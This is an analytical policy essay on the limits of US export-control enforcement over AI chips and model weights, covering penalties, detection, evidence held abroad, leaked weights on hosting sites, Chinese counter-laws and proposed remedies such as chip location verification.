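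Most of the extra money would pay for investigators. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the request for including 290 new special agents but doing nothing for licensing, guidance and outreach. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training has slowed while fines have risen. The criticism is fair, because two of the largest recent cases involved companies that had misunderstood the rules.

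ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at twice the value of the transaction or $374,474, whichever is higher. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations* gives the dollar figure, which the government did not raise for 2026. For a wilful violation, the maximum is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar an offender from trade in items subject to the EAR.

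The official in charge of export enforcement thinks the fines are too low to deter anyone. Peters points out that the law on arms exports allows fines of about $1.2 million per transaction (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise the maximum fine under ECRA to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

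A simple calculation shows why the multiple matters. If a dealer makes $40 of profit on every $100 of servers it diverts, the largest fine is $200. Leaving prison aside, smuggling pays on average unless the chance of a fine is at least

40 ÷ 200 = 20 percent.

With a fine of four times the value, a 10 percent chance would be enough.

The penalty formula suits goods with a price. If the Emirati company gave the file to a partner for free, it could argue that the transaction had no value, which would limit the penalty to $374,474 even though the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. BIS would reply that the value is what a buyer would have paid, but few closed models have ever had a market price. BIS could also charge each transfer separately.

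### Learning that it happened

The US government can miss even very large shipments of hardware. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, Huawei obtained enough components from TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips, and American officials learned of it only because "a tech blog discovered it". The research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei product and found a TSMC chip inside. A skilled engineer can often tell which factory made a chip by looking at it under a microscope.

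Examining a private model in this way requires access to the file. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the Emirati company's servers would show nothing missing.

The physical difference is large. The 760 H100 chips at the threshold of the November 2026 rule fill 95 servers, which weigh about 12 tonnes in total, have serial numbers and cross borders with customs papers. A model of one terabyte can cross a connection of ten gigabits per second in

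8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes, and no customs officer sees it.

BIS would most likely hear of the transfer from an unhappy employee, an intelligence agency or the American developer. The developer might notice that a new Chinese chatbot's answers are suspiciously similar to its own model's. Some developers train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question so that they can test suspected copies. A match would be good evidence that the chatbot descends from the American model, but it would not show who sent the file or when, and the chatbot's owner could say that it had bought the model in good faith.

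### Showing how much computing, and on whose chips

BIS doesn't need to know how the model in Case D was trained, because the case depends on the file's American origin. Other rules do depend on training, including Treasury's ban on investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Anyone can count the parameters in a published model file, but not the tokens used to train it. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, the usual estimate is 4.5 × 10²⁴ training operations if the developer used 15 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it used 40 trillion. An American investment in the developer would be lawful at the lower figure and illegal at the higher one, unless another test in the rule applied. Many developers publish their token counts, but one close to a legal threshold could stop publishing them. Satellite pictures can show a large data centre and its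 cooling equipment, but not which customer is using the chips.

The weights file is also poor evidence of whose chips the developer used. Sharma recounts that in August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format shows which chips DeepSeek hoped people would run the model on, but not which ones it had used for training. Eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on their own products the day it came out. Investigators would need purchase records, rental contracts, logs or a witness to prove that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips.

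Ownership records can also mislead. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into American companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. The original seller's paperwork would correctly show an American buyer.

When a company keeps good records and cooperates, BIS can prove a complicated chain of production. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million over sensors and automotive software made in Germany for Huawei. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that BIS applied the Huawei direct product rule. BIS treated chipmaking machines and microcontrollers, which were products of American technology, as major components of the plants that made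 the sensors and software.

The Bosch case matters for weights too, because BIS has now treated a place that produces software as a plant, which helps its argument that a data centre can be a plant under the same rule. But the case was only a settlement, and Bosch, which had reported its own violations, had good reasons not to fight over the meaning of "plant". A company that hopes to sell private weights to Huawei should still take the case seriously.

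### Proving knowledge and getting evidence abroad

BIS can fine a company for most unlicensed exports without proving the company knew it was breaking the law. But some rules apply only to people who know certain facts, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful.

In the best recent example, Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sold chip-design software to a Chinese customer that BIS identified as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. Some exports to an associated company took place after Cadence's own legal team had spotted the warning signs. Cadence pleaded guilty in the criminal case, and the combined penalties came to $140 million. Cadence admitted 61 violations, according to Miller & Chevalier.

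BIS can punish a company for sending files to a forbidden customer, but Cadence's emails and staff were within reach of an American court. In Case D the evidence is in Abu Dhabi and China, where American agents have no power to search. BIS officers abroad can inspect a site only with the host government's consent, and in China the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. Since October 2022 BIS has threatened to blacklist companies whose governments block an inspection for too long, but that threat means little to a company already on the Entity List.

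Even on a welcome visit, an officer could verify less about weights than about chips. The officer can count servers and compare their serial numbers with the sales records, but finding the model on the Emirati company's machines doesn't show that no other copy exists.

Chinese law makes it riskier to help American investigators. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign police or courts data stored there without official approval. A 2018 law on criminal cases applies the same rule to evidence and testimony. A Chinese engineer who knew where the file came from could break the law by telling BIS. France's 1968 blocking statute can also cause delays, but French officials have often helped American investigators.

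### Reaching a defendant while it still matters

Most of the people American prosecutors have caught over chips were in the United States. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The same month, the Justice Department announced the arrest of a California company owner over more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork to route them through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). No conviction in that case is publicly known.

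China has no extradition treaty with the United States. A third country that arrests a suspect for the United States also risks retaliation. Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in December 2018, and China detained two Canadians a few days later. Meng went home almost three years after her arrest under a deal with American prosecutors.

In Case D, BIS would therefore put most of its pressure on the Emirati company, which presumably still wants American chips and models. The Chinese recipient has the file and has already lost its access to American goods.

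Kessler says BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the money comes from big companies with American assets, which can pay and want to stay in business. A young laboratory in Beijing with no property in the United States could ignore a penalty.

Cases also take years. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, shipped chipmaking machines worth about $126 million to a listed Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, it agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). Chipmaking machines can stay useful for a decade or more, but AI models become outdated much faster. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind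 the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a case over a stolen or diverted model took four years, anyone could probably download a better model long before it ended.

A bill in Congress would extend the time limit for bringing export control cases from five years to ten, according to *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, 2026). The change would help BIS punish more offenders, which may deter others, but it would not contain a model that had already been exported.

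The Applied Materials case weakens one defence the Emirati company might try, which is that fine-tuning made the model a new Emirati product. Applied Materials had sent its machines to South Korea for assembly and testing, and its staff reasoned that this work had transformed them into Korean products. BIS replied that "substantial transformation" is a test for import duties and appears nowhere in the EAR.

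US agencies have sometimes tried to take away what an offender gained, as well as punish the offence. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. BIS could ask the Emirati company for a similar promise to delete the model as part of a settlement, but it could not check whether the Chinese recipient had deleted its copy.

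### Once the file is public

If the Chinese recipient puts the model online, BIS loses most of its remaining case against further transfers, because leaked weights may well count as published. The Emirati company would still be liable for the first transfer.

Published weights can be copied long before officials could identify the file and obtain an order against the website. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, says weights "are shared globally in minutes", though the largest models take longer. Kimi K3, at 2.7 terabytes, takes six hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second. By the time officials obtained an order, copies could be on public sites in several countries and on private drives that nobody can list.

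Other developers then modify the file. Alibaba said in 2025 that people had built more than 100,000 models on its Qwen family. A website can automatically recognise an exact copy of a forbidden file, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. Fine-tuning or compressing the model changes its weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches and someone has to investigate where the new file came from.

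The original developer can't fix mistakes in these copies either. When a software company finds a dangerous flaw, it can send out an update that most users install, but a downloaded model can run for years on a machine with no internet connection. Hedlin adds that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily.

Sharma compares getting people to delete a model with removing Chinese equipment from rural American telephone networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for that work, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and it was still unfinished after six years, even though the owner and location of each radio were known. Deleting a model costs nothing, but nobody can find everyone who has a copy or verify that they have deleted it.

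Controls on chips and rented computing can still affect who uses the biggest models at scale. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs more memory than a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips provides, so most people can run the full model only through a company that owns such servers. These controls matter less for smaller models, some of which run on a laptop.

### What pressure on hosts could do

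The American repository Hugging Face is an obvious target for enforcement. If it removed Kimi K3, many companies would never look for the model elsewhere, and programs that automatically download it from Hugging Face would stop working. Removal would probably slow a new model's spread most in the first few days.

Blocking downloads of a model on one site does not remove copies elsewhere. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on hateful posts from an internet forum, but people could still get it from other sources. GPT-4chan was a small model that interested mainly researchers and pranksters. A model that thousands of businesses want would have many more hosts. One possible host is ModelScope, a large repository run by Alibaba, which an American order to Hugging Face would not affect.

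The government would also need a legal basis. The EAR don't apply to published weights, and an order under emergency powers would conflict with the exemption for informational materials. Officials might rely on informal pressure instead. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. Hugging Face could use that decision only if weights, or its choice of what to host, count as speech, which is unsettled.

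Hosts that run a model for customers are more useful to the authorities than hosts that only store files, because they can see suspicious requests, keep records and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail and rely more on the firms that provide access to models. That approach is sensible for ordinary misuse, since many offenders will use the easiest service available, but it doesn't help against a foreign intelligence agency that runs the model on its own servers.

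Forcing American hosts to drop Chinese models would have a drawback for the government too. American security researchers can currently see on Hugging Face which models people modify and for what purpose. They would see less if that activity moved to ModelScope.

### Chinese laws against compliance

A company that complies with US export controls may break Chinese law. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations. The injured party can sue for damages in a Chinese court, and the government can freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions. Separate rules from January 2021 cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. Companies in China must report such restrictions within 30 days, and the Ministry of Commerce can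 order them not to comply with the foreign law, though a company can apply for an exemption.

In May 2025, after BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who implemented or helped implement the US measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

Suppose the Malaysian data centre in Case B cancels its Chinese customer's contract because BIS refuses a license. The customer could sue in China. The operator can probably ignore the judgment if it has no property or business there. But if its parent company also runs data centres in Shanghai, the judgment is a serious problem, and the operator may prefer to blame the cancellation on late payment or building repairs. That explanation protects the company but leaves BIS with poorer evidence about who was using the chips. Like Europe's blocking statute, the Chinese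 laws seldom make a large company defy Washington openly, but they do give it a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### Whether Beijing will control its own weights

China is also reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its own laboratories' most advanced models, according to Sharma. It could add model weights to its list of restricted exports, as it did with technology for personalised recommendations in August 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok.

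Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source", which some observers took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi also demanded security and controllability in the same speech, and that Chinese regulations regularly require development and security together. The speech therefore leaves room for Beijing either to allow the releases or to restrict them.

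A Chinese control would reach the developer in Case C before publication, which no American rule can do, because the developer's staff and computers are in China and officials there could forbid the release. The control would probably reduce the supply of strong open models worldwide, although files already released would stay available. American officials who worry about attackers using Chinese models might welcome it, but it would not keep those models from the Chinese army. China would also lose some of the foreign customers and goodwill it has gained through its open models, which is a good reason to expect a narrow control or none.

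### Rules that the government chose not to enforce

Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allied governments, before anyone had to comply with it, so nobody evaded its control on weights. The difficulties described above would all have come later, and a lack of agents or evidence played no part in the decision.

Trade talks with China have had a similar effect on other measures, including the rule on half-owned affiliates and the plan to list DeepSeek. BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-July 2026. S&P Global reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found this to be the longest gap since 2008. During that period, BIS asked Congress for its largest enforcement budget ever. When a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more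 enforcement, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

That position has some merit, since an agency with 299 enforcement positions may do better with fewer rules that it enforces. The fines of 2025 and 2026 show that it was enforcing some of them. But this kind of restraint is hard for outsiders to predict. A company that spent money preparing for the weights rule in early 2025 wasted it, and its managers may wait longer before complying with the next rule, a problem that more agents would not solve.

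### Whether delay is enough

Defenders of export controls reply that controls can work without stopping every violation. Customs officers miss most smuggled drugs, but having to smuggle them still raises their price. A Chinese developer that has to pay middlemen, split its training between sites and use older chips will train fewer models and release them later.

This argument is strong for chips. People close to Moonshot expect its next model to take about six months longer if it loses its overseas computing. If the best open models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, that delay would widen the gap to ten to thirteen months. Banks and hospitals could use that time to find and fix flaws in their systems, using the best closed models before attackers had anything as good. The benefit depends on them doing this work and on Chinese developers not making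 up the time with better methods.

Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be right, but a control can be worth having even if it causes only a few months' delay. The better objection is that this defense hardly works for weights. A license requirement may delay the spread of a private file for as long as the owner keeps it secure. Once someone publishes that file or an equally good one, the delay ends, but honest companies still have to apply for licenses.

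### Proposed remedies

Several proposals try to make chips easier to follow. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes t seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

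d = 300,000 km per second × t ÷ 2.

If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place.

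Location checks would have made the Super Micro scheme harder to hide. They would not help in Case B, where the chips are in Malaysia, as declared, and the customer is in China. The checks may also put off buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied. Nvidia now has its own reasons to show that it takes diversion seriously, and in late November 2026 it announced larger export-control and national-security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

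Duties on cloud providers are more promising for remote customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. No final version of that rule is publicly known. The November 2026 rule goes further in one respect by requiring foreign data centres to investigate their customers too.

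A provider can record who paid, how many chips the customer used and for how long, which is most of the evidence that investigators now lack. A respectable company can still deceive the provider by passing its computing time on to someone else, as some of the American firms in the CBS investigation did with chips. Regular reports of unusually large rentals would help BIS notice such arrangements, but small providers would find the reports expensive to produce, and honest customers may object to a foreign government learning about their projects.

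The same duty to check identities makes much less sense for downloads. Just Security warns that checking everyone who downloads an open model would destroy open access. It would also achieve little, because the first person to pass the check could share the file with everybody else, lawfully or not.

Shared enforcement would address the shortage of agents and evidence abroad. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about the final users of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Singaporean police could question witnesses and obtain bank records on their own authority, and they relied on Singapore's fraud law rather than the EAR. If the authorities in Malaysia and the Gulf did the same, smugglers would have fewer places to work from.

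No US ally is known to have a comparable law covering weights. In Case D, prosecutors in Abu Dhabi might treat the transfer as theft of the American developer's trade secrets if the company had broken its contract. They would have little reason to act if the developer had allowed the transfer and only the BIS license was missing.
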